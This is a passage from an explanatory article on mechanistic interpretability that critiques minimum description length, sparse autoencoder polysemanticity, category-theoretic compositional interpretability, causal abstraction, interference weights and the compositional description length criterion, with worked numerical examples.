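The losses in the last row match those of the original model 8% to 12% of the way through its training. The sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 reduced performance by a similar amount, though it replaced one layer of a far larger model, while VPD replaced nearly every weight matrix in a small one.

When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of subcomponents available to VPD eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the extra features they received. A count that levels off is better evidence of structure in the network than one that keeps growing with the number available. VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective.

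Some subcomponents span several of the usual units of a transformer. One pair, from the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, makes several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention. A circuit made of whole heads would split this mechanism among them and combine each part with the head's other functions.

The requirement about removals held only weakly. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the outputs of the original and altered models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the outputs are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40 after 320 steps. They do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can always add up the slight noise from many unused mechanisms. But they cannot yet say how much robustness is enough to combine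 explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that they are minimising the wrong quantity. They minimise the description length of the parameters, which is "merely a proxy measure", while researchers want a short description of the computation, including what happens at the nonlinear steps. For example, a rank-one matrix may feed a single number into 3,072 ReLU neurons. If each neuron scales that number and adds a different constant, the weighted sum of their outputs can be a curve with 3,072 bends. The matrix has rank one whether the curve has all those bends or is a straight line. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

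### How the choice of code changes the answer

Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which leaves the two-part method "in danger of becoming arbitrary". The example of dictionaries A and B is open to this objection. The formula counts the bits needed to name the active features one after another, as if their order mattered. A more compact code specifies the whole set at once, reducing the message from 1,100 to 886 bits for A and from 1,000 to 841 for B. Over 10 million tokens, switching to this code changes the dictionary with the lower total from B to A.

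The result for feature splitting also depends on the code. The figures for properties A and B assumed a separate code for each feature. A joint code would use the fact that "only A", "only B" and "both" exclude one another. The two-feature and three-feature versions carry the same information, so under the best joint code they would have the same description length, and MDL would rank them equally.

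A well-known theorem limits this freedom. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given sequence differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence. The constant hardly matters for gigabytes of data, but it could easily exceed the difference in length between two short explanations, so the theorem offers little help in choosing between them. The length of the shortest program, called the Kolmogorov complexity, is also uncomputable. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) therefore defines the description length of a transformer's function relative to a chosen code, as the length of the shortest hypothesis in that code that produces the function.

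Grünwald's own answer is *refined* MDL, which replaces the separate description of a hypothesis with a measure of how many different patterns a whole family of hypotheses can fit. It can distinguish families with the same number of parameters. For example, two classic laws, each with two adjustable parameters, relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it seems. When researchers generated small samples from one law, the other fitted them better 67% of the time because it is more flexible. Refined MDL corrects for this flexibility. However, the full method applies only to a limited number of well-behaved statistical families, and nobody has organised the possible explanations of a language model into such families.

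Researchers can still make comparisons less arbitrary by fixing the code before they see the results, since otherwise someone could assign the codeword "1" to a favourite explanation. They can also check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable codes. If two dictionaries differ by only 3%, their ranking may change, as A and B show over 10 million tokens. But a lookup table with an entry for every possible text will score badly under any code that counts the bits needed to describe the table.

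Researchers must also choose what to include in the data *D*. If *D* contains only a model's outputs, selection sort and insertion sort fit equally well, and MDL selects whichever has the shorter description. If *D* also contains the intermediate lists, the wrong algorithm needs extra bits to correct its steps wherever they differ from the model's. MDL itself does not require including these lists. Rissanen rejected the assumption that a true process generated the data, and Grünwald describes the preference for simplicity as a strategy for learning from limited samples, without implying that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network runs therefore have to include data about its intermediate steps in *D*.

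### Short descriptions that mix concepts

A good compression program turns readable text into what looks like random digits, so we have no general reason to expect a short description to be intelligible. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that sparse autoencoders can face a direct conflict between compression and intelligibility. They measure an autoencoder by its *rate* (the average number of active features), its *distortion* (the reconstruction error) and its *polysemanticity*, which is zero when every feature lines up with a single concept. They prove that lowering the permitted polysemanticity never improves the best achievable rate or distortion, and that in a simplified setting it can make them strictly worse.

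The conflict arises when concepts tend to occur together. Suppose "salt" and "pepper" appear together in 9% of texts, and each appears without the other in 1%. Suppose also that each concept the autoencoder fails to reconstruct adds one unit of error.

| Features | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One for "salt", one for "pepper" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Salt" only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One for both together | 0.09 | 0.02 |

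If features represent the concepts separately, rate and distortion always add up to 0.20, the average number of concepts per text. The mixed feature lowers the sum to 0.11. An autoencoder limited to one feature should therefore mix the concepts, even if the network treats them differently. Training it on text in which the concepts occur separately would remove the advantage of mixing them.

This may explain why the shortest description worked so well for handwritten digits. Strokes recur in many combinations, so separate features for them are also economical. Concepts in language often occur together in regular patterns, and an efficient code uses those patterns to shorten the description.

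The proof that reducing polysemanticity can carry a strict penalty assumes that the concepts are at right angles. Even measuring polysemanticity requires a list of the true concepts, which nobody has for a real model. Mencattini and colleagues therefore derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should meet, and tested the common measures on autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma. None clearly met the conditions, and scores based on labels from a language model did worse than much simpler ones.

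## Building an explanation of the whole from its parts

Even if an autoencoder had separate, correctly labelled features for "salt" and "pepper", a researcher would still have to explain how the model gets from those features to its next word. Ideally, the explanation of the whole model would follow from explanations of its parts and of how they fit together. Gauderis and colleagues call this property *compositionality*. A researcher should be able to predict the model's behaviour from its parts and trace a behaviour back to the parts that produced it. Both tasks require knowing how the parts are connected. For example, someone who knows that a circuit contains an AND gate and a NOT gate cannot predict its output without knowing which comes first.

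### Boxes, wires and functors

Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, offers a precise way to separate the parts from their arrangement. Consider a machine that receives two shapes, each a triangle or a square, and reports whether they differ. It first checks whether the shapes are the same, then reverses the answer:

$$\text{Shape},\ \text{Shape} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{same}\ }\; \text{Truth} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{not}\ }\; \text{Truth}.$$

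In a *string diagram* of this machine, each process is a box and each wire carries one type of data. Two Shape wires enter the box *same*, one Truth wire connects it to *not*, and another Truth wire leaves *not*. The types determine which connections are possible. For example, *same* cannot follow *not*, because *not* outputs a truth value and *same* needs two shapes.

A *category* consists of types, processes between them, and a rule for combining processes. If the output type of *f* matches the input type of *g*, the two combine into a process $g \circ f$, meaning "first *f*, then *g*". How a longer chain is grouped must not matter, so $h \circ (g \circ f) = (h \circ g) \circ f$, and every type must have a process that leaves it unchanged. The categories in this section also allow processes to run side by side.

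The diagram shows how the boxes connect, but not what they compute. A *functor* supplies this. It assigns a set of values to each wire and a function to each box, and it preserves composition:

$$[\![\text{not} \circ \text{same}]\!] = [\![\text{not}]\!] \circ [\![\text{same}]\!].$$

The same diagram can have several functors. Here are two:

| | Logical version | Numerical version |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Triangle or square | Any nonzero number (negative for triangle, positive for square) |
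| Truth | False or true | Any nonzero number (negative for false, positive for true) |
| *same* | True if the shapes match | Multiply the two numbers |
| *not* | Swap true and false | Change the sign |

If the numbers −3 and 2 stand for a triangle and a square, the numerical version computes −6 and then 6. The result is positive, so the shapes differ.

### Models and their interpretations

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) defines a *compositional model* as a structure (wires and boxes, with all the diagrams one can build from them), a semantics (a category of concrete processes, such as functions or probability distributions) and a functor from the first to the second. The functor only has to be specified on each wire and box, because that determines what every larger diagram computes. Decision trees, neural networks and transformers all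 fit the definition, so a model can be compositional in this sense and still be incomprehensible.

Understanding the model depends on whether it also has an *interpretation*, which has two parts. The *abstract* interpretation labels wires and boxes with human terms, such as "brightness" for a wire. The *concrete* interpretation gives meanings to particular values and functions, such as "dark" for 0 and "bright" for 1. The two must agree wherever both apply. An interpretation is *complete* if every wire and box has a label, and it is a complete *concrete* interpretation if every value on every wire also has a meaning.

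One example is a decision tree that predicts how many bicycles people will rent, given the temperature and the number of days since the start of 2011. The tree first checks whether at most 400 days have passed. If so, it checks whether at most 100 have passed, and otherwise it checks whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. In the string diagram, the box for each check passes the data to both branches, with a marker of 1 on the branch that applies and 0 on the other. At the top of the diagram, each of the four predictions counts only if its marker is 1.

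On day 250, the first box sends a 1 along its "yes" branch. The 100-day box then sends a 1 along its "no" branch, and every marker on the temperature side is 0, so the tree outputs the prediction for days 101 to 400. The interpretation is complete because every wire carries data that a person can name and every box applies a test that a person can understand. It also lets us draw conclusions about the whole tree, such as that temperature doesn't affect the prediction in the first 400 days.

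Suppose a dense layer of a neural network receives the same two inputs, and one of its neurons computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8T - 0.01D + 2)$, where *T* is the temperature and *D* is the number of days. On day 250 at 15 degrees, the neuron outputs 11.5. The diagram shows every multiplication and addition exactly, but its inner wires, including the one that carries this 11.5, have no meaning in human terms. Every input also connects to every neuron, so the wiring does not rule out any influence. Tull and colleagues reach the same conclusion about transformers, whose attention heads have no meaning until someone investigates them.

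Complete interpretations allow *rewrite explanations*. Suppose a model's parts satisfy two equations, one meaning that a yellow banana is also sweet and the other that anything sweet is tasty. Replacing one side of each equation with the other proves that the model will classify a yellow banana as tasty. The proof explains the output because every step involves only parts with known meanings.

The definition does not answer the hardest question, which is what makes a term "human-friendly". To guard against wrong labels, Gauderis and colleagues require that the label a box gets from its place in the diagram match the label someone would give it after studying what it computes. A box labelled "not" that left its input unchanged would fail this requirement.

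### Causal abstraction as a relation between functors

Researchers can use the same language to compare a network with a simpler algorithm. The numerical version of the shape machine is like a network, and the logical version is like an explanation of it. To translate from the first to the second, let $\tau$ replace each number with the shape or truth value that its sign stands for. The explanation is right about a box *c* if it makes no difference whether one translates before or after the box:

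$$\tau \circ L(c) = H(c) \circ \tau,$$

where $L(c)$ is what the box computes in the low-level model and $H(c)$ is what it computes in the high-level one. A family of translations that satisfies this equation for every box is a *natural transformation*. The shape machine meets the condition, because the sign of a product depends only on the signs of the two numbers.

If the equation holds for each box, it also holds for the whole machine. One can move $\tau$ past the boxes one at a time:

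$$\tau \circ L(\text{not}) \circ L(\text{same}) = H(\text{not}) \circ \tau \circ L(\text{same}) = H(\text{not}) \circ H(\text{same}) \circ \tau.$$

The argument works for any number of boxes, so a researcher can check each piece of an explanation separately and know that the pieces fit together.

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami define causal abstraction as a natural transformation of this kind. They prove that for standard probabilistic causal models, this definition is equivalent to the usual one in terms of interventions. Abstractions also compose, so if features are an abstraction of neurons and an algorithm is an abstraction of the features, then the algorithm is an abstraction of the neurons. Researchers can therefore explain a network in stages.

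Englberger and Dhami also work out which parts an explanation may leave out. An explanation may merge components. It may also delete a component and connect that component's inputs directly to whatever the component feeds, unless the component feeds two or more others. If a deleted component *U* influenced both *A* and *B*, the simplified diagram could make *A* and *B* look unrelated even though they vary together.

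*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) starts from *queries*, the questions someone wants to ask of a model, such as what it outputs for a given input or after an intervention on some variable. The same equation must hold, but for matching queries instead of matching boxes. The choice of queries determines how much the test establishes. Suppose the first box of a second network multiplies the two numbers and changes the sign, and its second box does nothing. This network gives the same answer as the original for any two shapes, so it passes the input-output query. But if a researcher sets the middle wire to "true", the algorithm outputs "false" while the network outputs "true".

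Lorenz and Tull propose *component-level* abstraction as a stronger condition. It pairs each box of the algorithm with a diagram of low-level boxes, and the equation must hold for every pair. In the simplest case, no translation is needed and the low-level diagram computes exactly the same function as the box. They say the definition of Englberger and Dhami, after a necessary correction, is a special case. They prove when an ordinary causal abstraction can be strengthened in this way, but they do not yet know how often typical examples qualify.

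These definitions clarify which checks are sufficient for an explanation of the whole, but they do not limit how complicated the translation $\tau$ may be. They therefore do not solve the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, that unrestricted alignment maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

### Defining interpretability by four symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, consider existing definitions of interpretability, including that of Tull and colleagues, too vague to test or to use in designing models. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires that some transformation leave an important property unchanged:

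- *Inference equivariance*: a person can translate an input into familiar terms and predict the answer, and this gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- *Information invariance*: the model can compress its input without losing anything relevant to the task. A classifier of cats and dogs does not need the brightness of each pixel.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's concepts pick out the same things as the person's, just as "black" and "noir" apply to the same objects.
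- *Structural invariance*: the model belongs to a class that the person can reason about. For someone who can only reason about linear relationships, it must be linear.

The first condition has the same form as the equation for causal abstraction, with a person's mental model in place of the algorithm. Barbiero and colleagues regard it as essential but insufficient, because someone who can predict a model's outputs may not understand how it works. It is also impractical to check directly. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. (They describe this as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually put at around $10^{80}$, but it is still far too many to test.)

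Information invariance is meant to solve this problem. If a model first reduces the image to a few concepts and then computes its answer from those, a person needs to check only the second step, which has far fewer possible inputs. However, this leaves the first step unverified. If the model's "whiskers" variable sometimes responds to grass, understanding perfectly how the model gets from "whiskers" to "cat" will not reveal the error.

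Gauderis and colleagues object that such strict conditions suit models designed to be interpretable, but are hard to apply to an already trained network. A language model's concepts may not match a person's. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to rate explanations on a scale from worse to better, and argue that their own framework leads to similar requirements. A scale is more useful for mechanistic interpretability, where exact agreement is rare. But once researchers accept approximate explanations of the parts, they can no longer assume that the explanation of the whole will be accurate.

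### How errors grow from step to step

In a crosscoder proof, each layer can magnify the errors of the layers before it, and the same is true of any explanation with several steps. Suppose an explanation has *n* steps that correspond to *n* steps of a model. Each step, starting from the model's true state, is wrong by at most *e*, and it can stretch an existing difference by a factor of at most *L*. The first error passes through all the later steps, the second through one fewer, and so on, so the total error $E_n$ satisfies

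$$E_n \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply *ne* if *L* is 1. The stretching factor matters much more than the number of steps:

| Stretching factor *L* | Limit after 12 steps | Limit after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.7*e* | 5.0*e* |
| 1 | 12*e* | 24*e* |
| 1.2 | 39.6*e* | 392*e* |
| 2 | 4,095*e* | 16.8 million *e* |

A factor slightly above 1 is natural for a transformer layer, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. If the update can multiply differences between inputs by at most 0.2, the layer can multiply them by at most 1.2. To guarantee a total error below 0.1 over 12 such layers, the explanation of each layer would need to be accurate to within about 0.0025.

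Like the bounds in compact proofs, this limit is a worst case. If each of 12 steps stretched differences by a factor of exactly 1.2 but the errors had independent random signs, the typical total would be about 13*e*. Still, a tolerance for each part does not determine how accurate the whole will be. Gauderis and colleagues ask that an explanation reconstruct every component to within a chosen tolerance, and argue that this necessarily recovers the model's overall behaviour. That is true if the tolerance is zero. Otherwise, researchers also need to know how much the steps stretch errors, or to test the assembled explanation directly.

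### Readable parts with misleading connections

Composition can also fail even when every part has a clear meaning, because the connections between the parts may be misleading. In a transformer, features affect one another through the residual stream. The strength of such a connection, called a *virtual weight*, is the dot product of the direction the first feature writes to and the direction the second reads from. Superposition makes these directions overlap, so unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them. In the pentagon of five features, for example, neighbours have a virtual weight of 0.31 although the network's task does not connect them.

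In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such accidental connections *interference weights*. In one experiment, they compressed a known set of connections among 128 features into 16 dimensions. The useful and accidental weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. Olah et al. suggest, with low confidence, that interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than on one prompt at a time.

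In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread). They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder and calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights that connect tokens, positions, features and output scores.

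When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", it correctly predicts "E" as the next token. The last token of the input is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. An imperfect set of features cannot be the cause, because the weight connects two ordinary tokens.

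The correct answer, "E", also depends on the combination of paths. The direct path from the current token and its position favours " Mrs", attention favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly, so it can't be predicted from the strongest effect of each path alone.

To separate useful weights from interference, the researchers measured two properties. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in prediction loss when they remove it, so harmful weights have negative values. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight *w*, this is

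$$\mathrm{eff}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where *a* lists what the weight adds to each token's logit on input *x*, and the variance weights each token by its output probability *p*. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has a low score because other paths make "utions" so improbable that raising its logit hardly matters. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked those weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top two pointed to "T" and "E", which both often continue a word in capitals.

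Large weights are sometimes a good guide to what activates a feature. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights come from Chinese characters and punctuation, as expected. But for a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights come from token positions. These weights hardly matter, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel. An accurate description of either path alone would still give the wrong idea of what activates the feature.

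Most of the virtual weights had so little effect that the researchers could remove them cheaply, starting with the least effective:

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The loss at the end of training was about 3.33, so even the last of these increases is small. However, 50 million weights are still far too many for a person to read, and 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Effectiveness also does not fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the middle of the range was mixed. Measuring helpfulness directly is more reliable but takes too much compute for large models.

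Whether an explanation should include interference depends on its purpose. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is part of the computation, so an exact account of the network has to include it, but an account of what the network has learned should leave it out. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore such weights, but they are not fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and an explanation without it might not predict those failures.

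Better rankings of the weights would probably not produce a readable model. In a random sample from the Transformer Circuits Thread study, 48% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, so well over 100 million would be worth keeping. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem is describing the model in terms of individual tokens and these particular features. A decomposition that grouped tokens by their role might replace many separate weights with a single rule, such as that tokens which end a word lead to tokens which begin one.

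## Compositional description length as a combined criterion

A single rule about token roles might replace thousands of virtual weights but be harder to state than any one of them. To compare such descriptions, researchers need a score that counts both the parts and the connections between them. Gauderis and colleagues propose one, *compositional description length*, which combines string diagrams and functors from category theory with a two-part code from minimum description length (MDL).

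### Labels that match what the parts do

They start from a model written as a diagram *D*, with a functor that assigns each box *f* the function $[\![f]\!]$ that it computes. The label that a box gets from its place in the diagram ($I_S$) must match the one that it gets from its function ($I_C$):

$$I_S(f) = I_C([\![f]\!]).$$

This is the *commuting* condition, and labels that meet it form a *compositional interpretation*. In the numerical version of the shape machine, the box *same* multiplies two numbers. Its label, "checks whether the shapes match", is right if someone who studied the multiplication and knew that the numbers' signs stand for shapes would choose the same label.

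Taken literally, the condition requires two boxes with the same function to have the same label, wherever they are. Gauderis and colleagues only partly discuss this consequence, which they want because it prevents superficial differences in structure from producing different labels. But changing a number's sign might mean "not" in one part of a model and turn a credit into a debt in another. A researcher could avoid the problem by recording what each wire carries as part of the function, but would then have to settle some of the interpretation in advance.

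A label must also be detailed enough to be useful. Under *compositional faithfulness*, it must be possible to reconstruct the function of every explained box from its label, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$d\big([\![f]\!],\; I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $I_C^*$ turns a label back into a function, and *d* measures how far apart two functions are. Suppose a box computes 2.03*x* for inputs between 0 and 1, and its label is "doubles its input". The reconstruction is 2*x*, which is off by at most 0.03, so the label passes if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and fails if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The label "a mathematical function" fails because it doesn't specify a particular function.

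The boxes can be any parts of the diagram, so this definition avoids the layer-by-layer comparison that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use. The researcher also chooses the data for *d*. Comparing on ordinary text is enough to support claims about ordinary text, but the comparison must include interventions to support causal claims. Errors can grow from one box to the next, so a tolerance for each box does not determine the accuracy of the whole diagram.

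### What the length includes

Among explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. Nobody has a standard way to measure the length of an explanation in human terms, so they use a sum that is at least as large:

$$L(M, I_S) = \underbrace{L(D)}_{\text{wiring}} + \underbrace{\sum_f L([\![f]\!])}_{\text{components}} + \underbrace{L(I_C)}_{\text{interpretation}}.$$

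The terms for wiring and components together make up the *representation complexity*, which depends only on the model, its decomposition and the chosen code. The last term, *interpretation complexity*, is like the length of a glossary that translates the functions in the diagram into terms the reader knows.

The definition has two advantages. It counts each kind of box only once, however often the diagram uses it, so an explanation gets credit for finding the same part in several places. Including the glossary also penalizes complicated translations. Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted alignment map can fit almost any algorithm to a network. A map that works like a huge lookup table would make the glossary enormous, but this guards against such maps only if someone measures the glossary.

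The proof that the sum is an upper bound has three steps:

1. The two ways of labelling agree, so the explanation of the whole model is the translation of its function: $L(I_S(D)) = L(I_C([\![D]\!]))$.
2. A sender can convey this translation by describing the function and the glossary and letting the receiver translate: $L(I_C([\![D]\!])) \le L([\![D]\!]) + L(I_C)$.
3. A sender can convey the function by describing each box and how the boxes connect, because a functor preserves composition: $L([\![D]\!]) \le L(D) + \sum_f L([\![f]\!])$.

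Substituting the third line into the second gives $L(I_S(D)) \le L(M, I_S)$. Both inequalities rely on the shortest message being no longer than any particular way of sending it. If length is measured by the shortest computer program, they hold up to a small constant. The second step also assumes that a glossary for the parts is enough to translate the whole.

### Compressive refinement

In 1979 Robert Kowalski summed up logic programming as "Algorithm = Logic + Control". Programmers can make a program faster by changing how it runs (the control) while keeping what it computes (the logic). Gauderis and colleagues likewise keep a model's function fixed and change its decomposition to make the model easier to understand.

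A *refinement* replaces each box with a diagram that computes the same function. It is *compressive* if it does not increase the representation complexity. In practice, only the output of the whole model has to stay the same, to within a tolerance.

Their worked example is a linear classifier that turns 64 input features into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Each weight costs 8 bits, and each box or wire costs 16. They compare three decompositions:

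- *Single box*: one matrix computes all four scores from all 64 features.
- *Entangled*: a box *f* turns the first 32 features into four numbers. The animal box uses these four numbers, and the colour box uses them together with the other 32 features.
- *Separated*: the colour box uses only the other 32 features, and the rest is unchanged.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Representation complexity |
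|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 bits |
| Entangled | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 bits |
| Separated | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 bits |

The last step cuts the wire from *f* to the colour box, which saves 16 bits for the wire and 64 bits for eight weights. Whether this changes the classifier depends on those weights. If *x* is the first 32 features and *z* the rest, the entangled version computes the colour scores as

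$$AFx + Bz,$$

where *F* is the matrix in box *f* and *A* contains the eight weights. Cutting the wire removes $AFx$, so it is exact for every input only if $AF = 0$. This is true if all eight weights are zero. It is also true if they cancel, for example if two outputs of *f* are always equal and *A* multiplies them by 3 and −3. Otherwise the cut changes the colour scores, and the researcher has to check that the change is within the tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues have the exact case in mind, since they describe the two mechanisms as entangled in the diagram but separate in what the model has learned.

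The step from one box to the entangled version is exact only if the animal scores don't depend on the last 32 features, which means that 64 weights in the original matrix are zero. Both savings therefore come from omitting weights that do nothing, and a code with a short codeword for zero would make them smaller. If each box or wire took 55 bits instead of 16, the entangled version would be longer than the single box. The final cut, however, saves bits whatever positive lengths the code assigns. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their code is naive and emphasize the direction of the change over the exact numbers.

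The same way of counting bits favours a fourth decomposition, which the paper does not mention. After the cut, *f* feeds only the animal box. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so a single matrix with 64 weights can replace the 136 weights in those two boxes. The total falls to 1,136 bits. Merging the boxes loses nothing of value in this example, but representation complexity does not favour keeping an intermediate step just because the model performs it.

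A refinement can also make the parts harder to interpret. It reduces the compositional description length, or leaves it unchanged, exactly when

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M),$$

where *M* is the original decomposition, *M′* is the refined one, and "rep" and "int" stand for representation and interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues call this the *parsimony criterion*. Cutting the wire saves 80 bits, so it passes unless the glossary grows by more than 80 bits. They state that the cut does not raise interpretation complexity. This is plausible, because the colour box now has fewer inputs, but they do not measure it.

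### Five levels of method

Gauderis and colleagues also use refinement to classify existing methods by how closely the new decomposition has to match the original model.

| Level | Example | Required match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output | No decomposition to match | Any difference between two mechanisms that compute the same function |
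| 1. Architectural | Attention heads | The model's own units, unchanged | Mechanisms that cross the boundaries between units or occupy part of one |
| 2. Piecewise | Transcoders | Each new part approximates the part it replaces | Patterns that span several parts |
| 3. Global | Attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the output on a given prompt | Only the output of the whole | Where in the original model a step happens |
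| 4. Intrinsic | Weight-sparse transformers | None | How any existing model works, since researchers study the new model itself |

Moving down the table gives researchers more freedom to find natural parts but makes it harder to trace those parts back to the original model. At level 3, for instance, they need an additional assumption, such as that the residual stream is linear, to locate a step in a specific component. Gauderis and colleagues include level 4 only as a limiting case.

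The faithfulness of a refined explanation depends heavily on where the refinement starts. Suppose a model runs insertion sort, and the starting diagram has one box for each pass. An exact box-by-box refinement must produce the same list after every pass, so it can't turn the program into selection sort. If only the final list has to match, selection sort is allowed, and the shorter program scores better. The strict definition also allows selection sort if the researcher starts with the whole program as a single box. Gauderis and colleagues do not give this example, but these conclusions follow from the definitions.

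### What the guarantee assumes

The paper's abstract describes a parsimony criterion under which compression "theoretically guarantees more concise, human-aligned explanations". But the criterion only rearranges the definition. The total is the sum of two terms, so it falls whenever one term falls by more than the other rises. This would be true whatever the terms measured, and it does not show that compression usually helps.

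The guarantee also requires the code to be what Gauderis and colleagues call *comonotonic*, meaning that a model with a shorter representation never has a higher interpretation complexity. Every compressive refinement then passes the criterion, since the left side of the inequality is at least zero and the right side is at most zero. The code must therefore already rank models by how easy they are to interpret, and Gauderis and colleagues note that the code in the animal-and-colour example does not.

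The paper suggests building the preference into the code by giving shorter codewords to representations that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical. These are reasonable guesses about what people find easy, but confirming them would require measuring interpretation complexity, which the paper never does. The definition also implies that if two readers disagree about which of two models is easier to interpret, no code can be comonotonic for both.

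Gauderis and colleagues recommend that readers who do not share the belief behind the code treat that belief as a hope. If the hope is wrong, the code is less efficient than it could be, but certain worst-case guarantees still hold. These guarantees concern only the code's length, so they do not rule out a short explanation that nobody understands.

In an extended abstract, Gauderis and colleagues state that faithfulness and complexity are both computable, but they also call the difficulty of interpretation subjective. Representation complexity is computable once someone has chosen a practical code. Measuring interpretation complexity would require experiments with people, such as giving participants several equally faithful decompositions of the same model and testing whether shorter ones help them predict its behaviour. Time also matters, because a short rule can take a person a very long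 time to apply. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, and suggest *epiplexity*, a measure designed for observers with limited computation, as a possible alternative.

### Whether a lower bound on length improves the explanation

The total is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so it can fall without that explanation getting shorter. For example, if the shortest explanation of the classifier takes 300 bits, reducing the representation from 1,824 to 1,744 bits brings the bound closer to 300, but the shortest explanation may still take 300 bits.

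For an exact refinement with the same glossary, the length of the explanation cannot change at all. Both decompositions compute the same function, so

$$I'_S(D') = I_C([\![D']\!]') = I_C([\![D]\!]) = I_S(D),$$

where the primes mark the refined version. The outer equalities are the commuting condition, and the middle one is the definition of an exact refinement. The explanation of the whole depends only on the function computed, so rearranging the parts leaves it as it was. Gauderis and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their definitions.

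The strict definition fits badly with the aim of telling mechanisms apart. Selection sort and insertion sort compute the same function, so as wholes they must receive the same explanation, perhaps "sorts the list". Gauderis and colleagues criticise saliency maps for this same failure to distinguish mechanisms. The two programs still differ in their parts. A diagram of selection sort would have a box labelled "find the smallest remaining number", and a diagram of insertion sort would have one labelled "insert the next number". A person who saw both diagrams could tell the methods apart. But under the strict definition, a labelled diagram can't be the explanation of the whole, because $I_C$ would have to return two different diagrams for one function.

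One solution is to count intermediate states as part of what a model computes. The sorting programs would then have different functions and could have different explanations. However, every refinement would also have to preserve those states, which would rule out much of the restructuring that makes refinement useful.

It seems simpler to drop the bound and define compositional description length as the description length of the labelled diagram itself. The measure then depends on the mechanism, and a compressive refinement that passes the parsimony criterion shortens the diagram that people read. Researchers would still need separate evidence that the boxes in the diagram match steps in the model.

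### Explanatory optimism

Gauderis and colleagues argue that compression and understanding usually go together, based on the weak principle of explanatory optimism. This conjecture covers only systems whose learned knowledge belongs to "some explanatory complexity class", and it does not specify the class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who formulated it, give some reason to expect that what models learn overlaps with what people understand. The world has regularities, training data reflects them, and a model generalises to the extent that it learns them. Compressing a model while keeping its important behaviour should remove redundant detail and leave those regularities, which are often the ones people use too. Gauderis and colleagues add that compression has often produced interpretable results in practice, for example with transcoders and sparse networks.

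Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an understandable explanation exists. The argument for compression also requires that explanation to be among the shortest. The "salt" and "pepper" features are a small-scale counterexample, because the most economical code merged two concepts that a person would keep separate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that models may sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics, and compressing those would not reveal a general principle.

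### Compositional sparsity

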